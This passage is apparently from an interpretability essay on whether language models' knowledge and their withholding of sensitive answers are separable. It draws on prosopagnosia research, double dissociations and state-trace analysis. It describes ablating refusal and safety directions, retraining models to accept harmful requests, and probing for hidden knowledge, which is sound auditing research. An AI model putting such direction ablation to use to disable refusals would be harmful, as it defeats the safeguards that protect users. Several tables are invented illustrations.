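This proof assumes that only one kind of resource varies, that neither task's curve falls as the resource grows, and that both patients have the same curves. The last assumption is safe if an experimenter performs both ablations on the same language model. DD2 still doesn't exclude overlapping systems, or two resources that the tasks use in different proportions.

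The assumption about the curves is less safe for withholding than for most tasks, because damage can increase refusals. A confused model may decline to answer because it can't make sense of the question. Suppose a mild ablation leaves recognition at 95% and refusals at 5%, while a severe one leaves recognition at 20% and raises refusals to 60%. The two ablations together meet DD2 even if they damage the same resource. To guard against this, the experimenter can subtract the refusal rate on matched harmless questions. If the severely damaged model also refuses 58% of those, only two percentage points of its refusal rate are due to sensitivity.

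### Patients who recognise faces without knowing it

Neuropsychologists have already had a long argument about whether hidden knowledge is intact knowledge. It concerns prosopagnosia, a condition in which people can no longer identify familiar faces after a brain injury, though they can still identify the same people by voice or name. In the 1980s, researchers found that some of these patients nevertheless responded to familiar faces on indirect tests. Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton (2024), in *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia using multiple different images*, describe several kinds of evidence for this covert recognition:

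- Familiar faces changed the electrical conductance of patients' skin more than unfamiliar ones did.
- Patients learned to pair a face with its true name faster than with a false one.
- When patients sorted printed names into categories such as politicians and pop stars, the faces shown with the names affected their speed.

*Non-conscious face recognition in patients with face agnosia* (1988) reports these skin responses in all four of its patients. Bauer's 1984 experiment adapted the guilty knowledge test, which is another name for the forensic method behind Dingeto's probe. Bauer and Dingeto both looked for recognition that went unreported, in Bauer's case because the patients couldn't report it.

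One explanation was that these patients' system for recognising faces was intact, but injury had cut it off from the processes responsible for awareness. This closely resembles the claim that a model's knowledge is intact and something else stops the model from stating it.

Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, proposed a simpler explanation, that the recognition system was damaged but not destroyed and that indirect tests pick up whatever knowledge a damaged network has left. To test this, they built a small artificial network with units for faces, names and facts about people, and lesioned the part that processed faces. The damaged network showed covert recognition on three quite different tasks, even though it had no intact recogniser cut off from report.

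Relearning is the easiest case to understand. Damage may weaken, without erasing, the connections between a face and its true name, so that they can no longer produce the name. Relearning the true name then takes smaller changes than learning a false one. *Savings in Relearning Face—Name Associations as Evidence for “Covert Recognition” in Prosopagnosia* argues that faster relearning is therefore compatible with impaired recognition, although researchers had used relearning more than any other test as evidence that recognition was intact. In terms of performance/resource curves, naming a face needs a lot of the resource, while relearning a name benefits from even a small amount.

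*Understanding covert recognition* (Burton, Young and colleagues, 1991) describes a rival to Farah and colleagues' network. The rival network has a unit for each known face, which passes activation to a unit for that person's identity, and the person seems familiar only when activation there crosses a threshold. The researchers reproduced the results of a patient known as PH by weakening only the connections between the face and identity units. Activation then stays below the threshold but can still affect how quickly the network responds to names. The damage is in a different place in each network, but in both, covert recognition comes from a weak signal in an impaired system.

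### The opposite pattern, and objections to the network

In *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition*, Tranel, Damasio and Damasio (1995) described four patients with damage to the lower middle part of both frontal lobes. The patients recognised familiar faces normally, but their skin responses, the covert measure of recognition, did not distinguish familiar faces from unfamiliar ones. A single weakened system can't explain this pattern. The researchers concluded that the brain processes the emotional significance of a face and factual information about it in separate, parallel systems.

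Compared with the prosopagnosic patients, the frontal patients did better at identifying faces and worse on skin conductance, the pattern DD2 requires. This is good evidence that a single resource doesn't drive both measures, but weaker evidence for a second system that recognises faces, because damage to this part of the frontal lobes also reduces skin responses to other emotionally arousing things. The patients may therefore have lost part of the machinery that produces the response. The finding also doesn't apply to relearning or the name-sorting tests. Schweinberger and Burton (2003), in *Covert recognition and the neural system for face processing*, concluded that skin conductance and the behavioural tests depend on partly different mechanisms.

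Young and Burton (1999), in *Simulating face recognition*, also found that the network of Farah and colleagues could simulate only the data it was designed to simulate, whereas the rival network usually passed tests beyond its original scope. Young and Burton had helped build the rival network, but their criticism is still serious. A network that reproduces covert recognition shows that residual knowledge could be enough to produce it, but the network would need to predict something new to show that residual knowledge is what patients have.

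Timing is also a problem for the damage explanation, because activation builds up slowly in a network with damaged visual units, so covert recognition should be late. Bobes, Lopera and colleagues (2004), in *Brain potentials reflect residual face processing in a case of prosopagnosia*, tested this on FE, a man who recognised only one of 50 family photographs. His electrical brain response to familiar faces began as early as it does in healthy people. However, it was distributed differently across the scalp from his response to differences he consciously noticed, so they suggested that it came from a separate route concerned with emotion. If so, its speed is weak evidence about the route he would have used to name the faces.

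Bobes and colleagues also showed FE 14 pairs of faces, each with one of his close relatives and a stranger. He chose the relative 8 times when asked whom he could confidently recognise, 10 times when asked who looked more trustworthy, and 12 times when asked who seemed less unfamiliar. They treated the last two scores as better than chance. By an exact binomial calculation, someone guessing would score at least 10 about 9% of the time and at least 12 less than 1% of the time, so only the last result is convincing. The difference between 8 and 12 is weak evidence that the wording of the question mattered.

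Small tests may also have exaggerated the gap between overt and covert recognition. Stone and Valentine (2003), in *Perspectives on Prosopagnosia and models of face recognition*, collected ten severely affected patients' scores on choosing the familiar face from two. Most of the original reports treated these scores as chance, but nine of the ten were above 50%, with an average of 55.5%. The average is significantly above chance only in a one-tailed test, so the evidence is tentative. An experimenter would need about 650 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a true score of 55.5% in a single patient, and one of the ten had only 16. If these patients do retain a little overt recognition, overt and covert recognition differ in degree, as a weakened system would predict. But Stone and Valentine point out that neither network clearly reproduces this slight success. In the network of Farah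 and colleagues, familiar faces should have made activity settle faster, but the difference had almost disappeared at levels of damage where other covert effects remained.

### Provoked recognition and where the dispute stands

Perhaps the most informative evidence came from patients who suddenly recognised faces. Pitcher and colleagues describe PV, who looked at eight faces together and could name none of them. When the experimenters told her that all eight had the same profession, she realised that they were politicians, named seven and gave biographical details of the eighth. She said they were the first faces she had recognised in 15 years. The same procedure worked for eight actors, but not for singers or television personalities. When she later saw the faces one at a time, she recognised none.

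If injury had cut an intact recogniser off from awareness, extra information about the faces should not have helped, because nothing could get through. If the signal was merely weak, extra information could have raised it above the threshold. Pitcher and colleagues say that provoked recognition severely challenged the disconnection account for this reason. Supporters of the damaged-network account still disagreed about the details. In *Simulation and explanation*, Burton and Young (1999) list three points on which they differed from O'Reilly and Farah: how to explain provoked recognition, what a network should model, and how much it matters that knowledge is spread over many units.

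Pitcher and colleagues obtained a similar effect by showing a patient, Herschel, several photographs of the same person. In the first session, he could not recognise six of ten famous people from any single photograph. When he saw six photographs of each person together, he recognised three of those six people, including King Charles and Paul McCartney. He never claimed to recognise a stranger. The effect was unstable, and some of it may have been ordinary fluctuation, since five weeks later he recognised two single photographs of King Charles before seeing the photographs together. But whenever he recognised a single photograph of someone, he also recognised that person from the group of photographs, which suggests that seeing several at once did help.

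*Acquired prosopagnosia* (Davies-Thompson, Pancaroglu and Barton, 2014) describes the mechanisms of covert recognition as still under debate, but reports one finding that favours residual knowledge: unrecognised faces affect responses to names more in patients who retain more overt recognition. This would be expected if covert recognition came from a weakened network, but not if it came from a separate intact pathway. Pitcher and colleagues also favour a damaged but surviving system.

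The best explanation therefore depends partly on the type of test. For relearning and name-sorting, it is now residual function in a damaged system. Skin responses probably depend at least partly on a separate route. *Residual fMRI sensitivity for identity changes in acquired prosopagnosia* suggests the same division as a possibility. A patient with only moderate prosopagnosia and no covert recognition of any kind would give researchers reason to doubt both networks, but Stone and Valentine knew of no such case in 2003.

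### Reading an answer that the model no longer gives

When a probe still finds the right answer after a model has stopped giving it, the result is ambiguous in much the same way as a skin-conductance result. The model's knowledge may be intact but cut off from its output, or it may be too weak to produce an answer but still strong enough for the probe to detect.

The probe usually has the easier task, since it recognises an answer among a few options and the model has to recall one. The size of this advantage can be calculated. Suppose that each candidate answer has a signal with normally distributed noise and a standard deviation of 1, and that the right answer's signal is higher than the others by d on average. The chance that the right answer has the highest signal among m candidates is:

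P = ∫ φ(x − d) · Φ(x)^(m − 1) dx

Here φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability that a wrong candidate's signal is below x. The table compares a probe that chooses among four candidates with a model that chooses among 1,000, using the same signal for both.

| Strength of the signal d | Probe, 4 candidates | Model, 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 100% | 95% |
| 2 | 82% | 12% |

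If an ablation weakened the signal from 5 to 2, the probe would be right 82% of the time and the model only 12% of the time. An experimenter might well conclude that the facts were intact and that something was keeping the model from stating them, even though the ablation had blocked nothing and had simply removed 60% of the signal.

The experimenter can distinguish these explanations by giving the probe the same 1,000 candidates. The probe would be right about 12% of the time if the signal were weakened, and about 95% of the time if it were intact but blocked. Noise in real signals won't match the formula's assumptions so neatly, so comparing the probe's accuracy on this harder task before and after the ablation is safer than relying on the formula.

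FE's case suggests checking when the signal appears. If a probe can read the answer at the same layer and as strongly as in the intact model, a block later in the network becomes more plausible. If the answer appears only in later layers, or more faintly, the ablation has probably damaged retrieval. As with FE, a normal signal is good evidence only if the model uses it to answer.

The experimenter can also try to prompt the answer, as PV's experimenters did, by adding cues such as the decade of an event or a person's profession. A control model that never learned the fact should get the same cues, to check that they don't give the answer away. If the cues help the ablated model much more than the control model, some usable knowledge has survived and the ablation has not completely blocked it from reaching the output.

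Cues can test withholding in the same way. In the one-signal example, the ablation reduced s to 0.5 and withholding to 3%. If more explicit wording raised s by 0.4, withholding would return to 77%. If the ablation had instead removed a component essential to withholding, the model would keep answering no matter how explicit the question became.

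## Looking for the reverse pattern

The five-step argument relies on a model that has stopped withholding but kept its knowledge. The reverse pattern would be a model that has lost its facts about, say, Tiananmen but declines questions about it as often as before.

### What the test involves

The experimenter needs two interventions on the same model, W to stop the withholding and K to remove the facts. K can either ablate the components that retrieve the facts or use unlearning. After K alone, the model still refuses, so its responses don't show whether the facts are gone. The experimenter therefore has to apply W and K together and check whether the model now gives wrong answers.

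The table gives invented results for such an experiment. The harmless questions match the sensitive ones in difficulty, and K has removed the facts behind both.

| Interventions | Refuses sensitive questions | Refuses harmless questions | Correct on sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| W | 4% | 2% | 80% |
| K | 88% | 40% | 1% |
| W and K | 41% | 40% | 5% |

Adding K to W cuts correct answers from 80% to 5%, so K worked. With K alone, the model refuses 88% of the sensitive questions and 40% of the harmless ones. It probably refuses the harmless ones because its developer trained it to admit when it doesn't know something. Some of its refusals of sensitive questions could have the same cause, so the 88% may not show the reverse pattern.

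If sensitivity makes the model refuse at a rate s, and ignorance independently makes it refuse at a rate i, then:

P(refuse) = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − i)

With i at 0.40, a total of 88% gives an s of 0.80, down from 0.90 in the intact model, so withholding has mostly survived. If the total had been 41%, s would have been about 0.02, and nearly all the refusals would have come from ignorance.

Researchers seldom run this test, probably for several reasons. Most of them want to know whether a safety measure can fail or what a model is hiding, and they can find out either using W alone. K is also harder to carry out. A single direction can influence refusals on many topics, but a topic involves many facts, which are difficult to remove without damaging the model's understanding of the question. Dingeto's unlearning run on cybersecurity, for example, also made biology and chemistry harder to read. Finally,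 researchers who keep only the questions a model can answer, which is a sensible way to measure withholding, discard the cases needed for the reverse test.

The nearest evidence therefore comes from experiments on related pairs of abilities.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, investigated whether a model represents a request's harmfulness separately from its own refusal. The two usually occur together, so the researchers collected four groups of instructions: harmful ones the model refused, harmless ones it accepted, harmful ones it accepted and harmless ones it refused.

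They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. The model has the whole instruction available at both tokens, so a difference between them reflects further processing.

The activations for refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones formed two clusters. The researchers checked which cluster was closer to the exceptions, which were harmful instructions the model accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the last token of the instruction, the exceptions were closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness. At the last token of the prompt, they were closer to the cluster that matched whether the model had accepted or refused them.

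The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. But adding either one made models refuse harmless instructions, so the harmfulness direction might have been another refusal direction.

To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues designed a reply-inversion test. They added a question to each instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and prompted the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that classifies an instruction as harmful then has to give an answer that sounds like agreement.

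| Request | No steering | Steering along harmfulness | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | "No" | "Certainly" | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" |

The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing. A direction that merely produced refusals would not make a model answer "Certainly" about a cake.

The result for the refusal direction is weaker, because a direction that pushes the model towards saying "No" would produce it whatever the model judged. The researchers concluded that the direction leaves the model's judgement of harm alone, because the answer about the cake stayed "No". However, the refusal direction also changed the answer about harmful requests to "No", which is wrong. In a discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the refusal rate they reported for this test was the rate of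 "No" answers, and said that the direction may act shallowly, by producing words of refusal. A fairer test would use neutral answers, such as A and B, and swap their meanings halfway through.

Retraining gives better evidence that judgement can survive a change in refusal. When the researchers retrained models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal remained largely unchanged. This supports the claim that judgement and refusal have different directions, and half of the claim that they vary independently. Evidence for the other half would have to come from an intervention that changed the judgement and left refusals alone, but steering along the harmfulness direction changed both. We would expect this if the model detects harm first and then decides whether to refuse. However, the model also refused some harmless requests, which suggests that it can reach a refusal without this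 signal.

Zhao and colleagues separated two stages of withholding, but they did not measure whether the model knew the answers. A model can recognise that a request for a poison recipe is harmful without knowing any recipes.

### Declining because of danger and declining because of ignorance

The calculation for the reverse test was based on the assumption that sensitivity and ignorance cause refusals independently. Three studies from 2026 provide evidence about that assumption, but their findings conflict.

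Aaliyan (2026), in *Two Refusals or One?*, computed one direction for safety refusals and another for abstention, where the model declines because it lacks the knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between them averaged 0.049 across layers and never exceeded 0.183. The strongest ablation of the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16%, while abstention went from 82% to 88%, a change that could easily be chance.

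This is a clean single dissociation between two kinds of refusal. Aaliyan also tested the reverse by ablating the abstention direction, but this had only a weak effect, even though a probe could identify the relevant prompts with perfect accuracy on new examples. The study therefore supports the claim that the two kinds of refusal have different directions, but provides only half the evidence needed to show that they vary independently.

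Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, keeping the topic and format the same within each set. One prompt asked about something fictional or unsupported, another asked for something real but sensitive, and two controls were similar questions that a model should answer. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike.

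Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found less geometric overlap but a clear effect on behaviour. They built pairs of prompts from shared templates, changing only the part that should make the model decline. In Qwen3-4B the cosine was 0.19 at the most effective layers, yet steering along the safety direction also changed how often the model abstained from ignorance. In one example, they asked who played a nonexistent character, and the model said it couldn't recall her. After they subtracted the safety direction, it named a nonexistent actress.

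Part of the disagreement about cosines may come from the prompts. Suppose that each measured direction is the sum of a shared part r and a private part of length p, with all the parts at right angles. The cosine between the two directions is then:

c = |r|² / (|r|² + p²)

The value of c is 0.2 when the private parts are twice as long as the shared part, and 0.8 when they are half as long. Topic differences between the two kinds of prompt can lengthen the private parts even when those differences are unrelated to refusal. Son and colleagues matched topics across both kinds of prompt, whereas Itai and colleagues matched the wording only within each pair.

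Son and colleagues' method could also exaggerate the overlap. They kept only sets in which all six models refused both prompts they should refuse, and they took activations at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues had found that activations reflect behaviour. The shared direction they found may therefore partly represent the apology that the model is about to write. In the final layer of one model, it favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret". But the two directions were most alike a quarter to halfway through the network, which is early for choosing words.

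They also report that 92 to 95% of each direction's length lies along the shared one. This follows from the cosine, c, so it adds no evidence. The projection of each direction onto the line midway between them is √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.92 when c is 0.70. A test with probes is more informative. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised refusals from ignorance, with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86. A probe trained on refusals from ignorance recognised safety refusals with an accuracy of only 0.58 to 0.63, where chance is 0.50.

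The effects on behaviour are easier to reconcile, because removing a direction and steering along it affect the other direction by different amounts. Removing the safety direction at α = 1 reduces the difference between answerable and unanswerable prompts, measured along the abstention direction, by a fraction c², where c is the cosine between the two directions. With Aaliyan's highest cosine, the reduction is about 3%, so it is unsurprising that abstention survived. Steering by an amount m shifts the activation along the other direction by c·m. Itai and colleagues used an m of 16, which at a cosine of 0.19 gives a shift of about 3, and they found noticeable effects even from small amounts of steering. If the cosine is 0.75, as Son and colleagues suggest, even a clean removal of the safety direction would remove 56% of the abstention signal.

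The two studies that found overlap are evidence against separate systems for the two kinds of refusal, and they also cast doubt on the reverse test's independence assumption. An experimenter can check that assumption by testing whether W reduces refusals of harmless questions after K. In the invented results, the refusal rate for these questions is 40% with or without W. If W cut that rate to 5%, it would be disabling refusals in general, including those caused by ignorance.

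A model can also represent that a question has no answer and still try to answer it. In an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with 3,369 questions, a probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97%, but the model declined only 24% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones. At most, this suggests that the model represents unanswerability and declines to answer along different directions in its activations. The unanswerable questions included hypothetical and subjective ones, so the probe may have detected the type of question instead. A small language model also labelled the replies, so some labels may be wrong. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model abstains whenever its activations indicate that it can't answer.

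### Why a right angle is not independence

Two mechanisms can still affect each other when the cosine between their directions is near zero, so Wollschläger and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, based on the angles between those directions and the activations at every layer.

Researchers could apply this standard to knowing and withholding by ablating the withholding direction and tracking a recognition direction, such as Dingeto's, through all the later layers. They would then ablate the recognition direction and track the withholding direction in the same way. This would be much better evidence than a single cosine similarity.

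The standard relies on angles, which depend on the length of the whole activation as well as on the reading along one direction. If a direction v accounts for a fraction f of an activation's length, removing it multiplies that length by √(1 − f²). Readings along directions perpendicular to v stay the same at that point, but their cosines grow by a factor of 1/√(1 − f²), a 25% increase when f is 0.6. The readings are therefore worth reporting along with the angles.

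Even two directions that pass may belong to the same ability. Wollschläger and colleagues found independent directions that all influence refusal, and ablating more of them together had a larger effect. They interpret these directions as separate mechanisms. If they are right, a model can produce one behaviour in several ways, so an experimenter who finds two independent directions still has to show that one serves knowing and the other withholding.

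### Using information that a character lacks

In role-playing experiments, the experimenter can put the secret in the prompt and doesn't have to establish whether the model learned it. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models speak as characters who could not hear or understand part of a conversation. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. A character who speaks no Spanish is then asked what they said.

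A model might mention a warehouse by luck, so each scene had a twin that differed only in the hidden object and place. Zhang subtracted the rate at which replies mentioned the twin's facts from the rate at which they mentioned their own scene's facts:

net use = P(mentions own facts) − P(mentions the twin's facts)

A model that guessed without using the hidden speech would have a net use of zero on average. Across 11 models with public weights, net use was 66.7 percentage points when the scene description indicated that the character didn't know the language, and 72.2 when it marked English speech as inaudible.

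The models mostly understood the restriction. In a separate prompt, Zhang asked them whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For the language scenes, ten of the 11 models answered correctly at least 87% of the time. In the scenes where models answered correctly, net use was still 68.4 points. A correct answer shows that the model could work out the restriction, but not that it did so while playing the character.

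Many proprietary models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 had a net use of no more than 1 point in the main conditions, and they still used information that the character was allowed to have. Claude Sonnet 5.5's net use reached 26 points in the language scenes but fell to 3 with more reasoning.

Small changes in presentation could make a compliant model fail. Gemma 4 31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene's description, and Qwen3.8 27B went from 9 to 68 when Zhang changed only the character sheet. The hidden fact was in the prompt throughout, so withholding varied while the information stayed available. This supports half of the claim that knowing and withholding vary independently. The other half is the reverse pattern, in which the information disappears and the withholding remains, and these results don't include it. They also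 give no evidence about components, because Zhang changed the prompts and not the networks.

### What a crossover would leave open

If someone finds the reverse pattern, and the two ablations together form a crossover, that would rule out damage to a single shared resource, under the assumptions given earlier. It still would not show that knowing and withholding are separate systems.

In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines two tasks that share almost all their machinery, except that each has one tiny component of its own. Damaging each component in turn produces a double dissociation, which can be arbitrarily extreme. His example is one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another for whom the reverse is true. Someone who knew no anatomy might conclude that people digest prawns and peanuts in separate systems.

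The example refutes only the strongest of the four claims. Prawns and peanuts involve different chemical processes at some point, so the claim of distinct components is still true. In a language model, a crossover could similarly come from two small parts at the end of a long shared computation. That may not matter to an auditor who needs only one component that affects withholding alone, but the phrase "separate systems" would badly mislead someone who wants to describe how the model works.

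Even distinct components are not guaranteed. Chater's other example is a javelin thrower and a shot-putter with blisters on different parts of the hand. Both sports use the whole hand, but they put pressure on different places. Davies describes the same possibility with two modules, M₁ and M₂, that both tasks use in different proportions. To put numbers on it, let m₁ and m₂ be the share of each module that still works, and suppose:

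knowing = 0.7m₁ + 0.3m₂

withholding = 0.3m₁ + 0.7m₂

Suppose also that each ability looks normal as long as its total is at least 0.75, and fails below that.

| Damage | Knowing | Withholding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00, normal | 1.00, normal |
| Half of M₁ | 0.65, fails | 0.85, normal |
| Half of M₂ | 0.85, normal | 0.65, fails |
| All of M₁ | 0.30, fails | 0.70, fails |
| All of M₂ | 0.70, fails | 0.30, fails |

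Partial damage produces a perfect double dissociation even though neither ability has its own module, while complete damage reveals the overlap. This is another reason to ablate a component completely and to use tests sensitive enough to detect the drop from 1.00 to 0.85.

Complete ablation doesn't help with Chater's next case, which depends on backup strategies. Someone with an injured right hand can't write on a blackboard but can pick fruit with the left. Someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. Both tasks normally use the right hand and the legs to the same degree, and they dissociate only because each has a substitute for a different body part. Language models have components that compensate for others, so this could happen in an ablation experiment. Ablating the backups too, as Gong and colleagues did, would reveal it.

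There may also be no discrete parts to find. Shallice's two patients have blind spots in different regions of one continuous map, and refusal in language models might be similar. Wollschläger and colleagues found regions of up to five dimensions in the activation space of every model they tested, and any direction they sampled from these regions tended to influence refusal. Two directions from the same region could have different effects on different prompts without being separate mechanisms.

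### Crossed deficits in damaged networks

Researchers have produced several of these patterns in artificial networks. Davies describes a working version of the two-module example, in which David Plaut damaged a network that reads words by way of their meanings. The network's forward connections make a first estimate of a word's meaning, and its feedback connections refine it. Removing 20% of one set of forward connections severely impaired its reading of abstract words but largely spared its reading of concrete ones. Removing 70% of the feedback connections impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. Both the forward and feedback connections process both kinds of word, but concrete words have more features of meaning, so they benefit more from refinement.

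Christopher Kello and colleagues produced a double dissociation by changing only one parameter in a trained network. The parameter was input gain, a number that multiplies the signals reaching the network's middle units. When the gain was too low, the network handled new items better than exceptions to the rules, and when it was too high, the pattern reversed. The proof that a crossover rules out a single resource doesn't apply here, because moving the parameter in either direction does damage. An experimenter who amplifies a direction in one condition and reverses it in another could create the same kind of double dissociation in a language model.

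*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a simple electrical system with systematic lesions and argues that, even in a modular system, double dissociations typically don't reveal the modules.

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct current example. The researchers zeroed between 25% and 100% of the weights in selected parts of five small language models. They then scored 112,426 outputs for symptoms that clinicians look for in patients with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage.

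Damage to feed-forward blocks made vague, repetitive and off-topic text more common, whereas damage to attention blocks disproportionately caused problems with fluency and word forms. Damage to early layers caused more errors of grammar and meaning, and damage to late-middle layers caused more problems with fluency and word forms. The broad contrast between the two kinds of block held in several checks, including one that used a different scoring model and one that compared lesions causing similar numbers of symptoms.

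The differences between feed-forward and attention damage are too small to show that one module handles meaning and another handles fluency. Feed-forward damage produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses, and attention damage did so in 56.8%. Unclear meaning was only 2.2 percentage points more common after feed-forward damage than the average for all lesions. Both kinds of block contribute to all these aspects of language, in somewhat different proportions. Roll and colleagues treat a lesion as a stress test, not as a measurement of what a component normally does.

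Their results also suggest that such patterns may be harder to detect in larger models. In a 7-billion-parameter model, ablating any single layer's component produced no detectable symptoms, and the contrast reappeared only when they damaged several layers together. So if knowledge survives the ablation of one component in a large model, it might have survived almost any single ablation.

### How the explanations compete

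Davies replies that we still have to weigh each of these possible explanations against the others. Other evidence about the body makes separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts very improbable, so nobody believes in them. Without that evidence, they might be a reasonable first guess.

Davies credits artificial networks with making the competition between explanations more serious. When psychologists had only box-and-arrow diagrams, they could sketch an explanation of a double dissociation with two boxes but not with one. Networks such as Plaut's show in detail how a system without a separate module for each task could produce the same result. Following Lipton, Davies distinguishes the likeliest explanation, the most probable on the evidence, from the loveliest, which would provide the most understanding if true. A theory of separate mechanisms is often lovely because it is simple,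 and a researcher can mistake its loveliness for evidence that it is likely.

Davies also points out that a theory of two modules allows a double dissociation, if damage can reach each module without the other, but does not predict one. Failing to find the reverse pattern in a language model would therefore be weak evidence against distinct components, unless the search included interventions that could remove the knowledge alone.

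How often each half of the pattern occurs can help decide between explanations. In Plunkett and Bandelow's randomly damaged single-route network, one half was more than a hundred times as common as the other. They argued that damage to a two-route network might produce a more even balance. An experimenter could make many random ablations of equal size in a language model, then count how many stop withholding but spare knowledge and how many do the reverse. A ratio of a hundred to one would make a single mechanism more plausible, although two mechanisms could also give a lopsided count if one were much larger or more fragile.

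## Counting the underlying quantities with state-trace analysis

Researchers can also compare explanations by working out how many unobserved quantities must have changed across all the conditions of an experiment. Donald Bamber introduced a method for this, state-trace analysis, in 1979. The experimenter measures two abilities under several conditions and plots one score against the other, with one point for each condition. The points fall on one curve if a single quantity drives both scores, but they can spread over an area if two quantities vary.

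Psychologists call these quantities parameters, meaning anything unobserved that varies between conditions and affects the scores, such as how strongly a model registers that a question is sensitive. Here the word does not refer to a network's weights, which engineers also call parameters.

### Why one parameter gives one curve

Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, describe the method using two kinds of function. An input function f turns the conditions of the experiment into a value of the parameter θ, and output functions g₁ and g₂ turn θ into the two scores:

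θ = f(conditions)

recognition = g₁(θ)

withholding = g₂(θ)

The experimenter doesn't need to know any of these functions. Suppose only that recognition always rises with θ. Each recognition score then corresponds to one value of θ, which fixes the withholding score too:

withholding = g₂(g₁⁻¹(recognition))

The parameter has dropped out, so withholding is now a function of recognition. In the earlier example of one signal behind two measures, the log-odds of withholding equal the log-odds of recognition minus 6, however strong the signal is. An ablation, a change of language or a new prompt could move the model along that curve but not off it.

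With r parameters and at least r measures, the points lie in an r-dimensional set, which is a curve for one parameter and a surface for two. On a plot of two measures, two parameters can fill an area, so an experimenter can't tell two parameters from five. Adding a third measure, such as how accurately a probe detects the question's topic, would help because two parameters would keep the points on a surface in the three-dimensional plot, while three or more could fill a volume.

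The proof requires that (1) different parameter values produce different sets of scores, (2) small changes in the parameters produce only small changes in the scores, and (3) nearly equal scores come from nearly equal parameter values. Without the first condition, a single parameter could trace a path that fills an area. Ashby and Bamber consider the conditions very weak and know of few psychological models that break them. A language model may break the second on individual questions, where a slight change in an activation can switch the reply from an answer to a refusal. The refusal rate over hundreds of questions should change more smoothly, because different questions will switch at different points.

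Ashby and Bamber illustrate the method with a cannon. The gunner varies the angle of the barrel, the amount of powder and the weight of the ball, but these affect the flight only through the ball's upward speed u and horizontal speed v as it leaves the barrel. With gravity g and no air resistance:

greatest height = u² / 2g

time in the air = 2u / g

distance = 2uv / g

Two parameters vary, so a plot of all three measures is a surface. But if someone recorded only height and time, every shot would fall on one curve, height = g × time² / 8, because neither measure depends on v. A single curve therefore doesn't establish that only one parameter varied. An ablation experiment could mislead in the same way. If the experimenter counts correct answers and refusals in the same replies, and the model never answers wrongly, the two percentages always add up to 100. The points then fall on a straight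 line however many parameters vary, which is another reason to test recognition separately.

### A design for language models

Researchers do not seem to have published a state-trace analysis of withholding in a language model, but the design would be simple. The experimenter ablates one component at several strengths α between 0 and 1, asks the questions in two languages at each strength, and plots withholding against recognition. The points for each language will usually form a curve as the ablation gets stronger. The experimenter then checks whether both languages fall on the same curve.

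Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, note that the two groups of points must overlap on at least one axis. If the model scored higher in Chinese than in English on both measures at every strength, a single rising curve could pass through both groups, and the experiment would be uninformative. The range of strengths must therefore be wide enough for the scores of a weakened model in one language to overlap with those of a less weakened model in the other.

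The recognition test also has to be equally hard in both languages. If a poor translation made the Chinese answer options confusing, recognition scores would fall in Chinese while withholding stayed the same, and the plot would show a second curve caused by the translation rather than the model's mechanisms. The experimenter can check for this with harmless questions, on which recognition should be about equal in the two languages. Alternatively, the experimenter can use one language and vary how explicitly the question mentions politics, because the answer options can then stay the same.

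The experimenter can use a second ablation instead of a second language. They would disable component C at several strengths, restore it, and then disable component D at several strengths, using the same questions throughout. Both curves start from the intact model. If both ablations only reduce one shared resource, the curves will coincide. This design is better for testing whether knowing and withholding have distinct components, because changing the language may alter many things besides the component of interest.

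### A worked example in two languages

The table gives invented scores for a model tested in English and Chinese.

| Ablation | English recognition | English withholding | Chinese recognition | Chinese withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Half strength | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Full strength | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Within each language, recognition and withholding fall together, as they would if the ablation weakened a single signal. But a single signal would also put all six points on one rising curve, where withholding never decreases as recognition increases. In order of increasing recognition, the withholding scores are 0.30, 0.10, 0.60, 0.25, 0.85 and 0.40, which decrease three times.

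Five pairs of points are in the wrong order, with the English point higher on recognition and lower on withholding. Sampling error might explain some of these reversals. If each score comes from 400 independent questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores p and q is:

√[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / 400]

A reversal is convincing only if both differences are real, so the smaller of the two, in standard errors, is the one that matters.

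| English point | Chinese point | Difference in recognition | Difference in withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | Half strength | 0.18 (5.7 standard errors) | 0.20 (5.8) |
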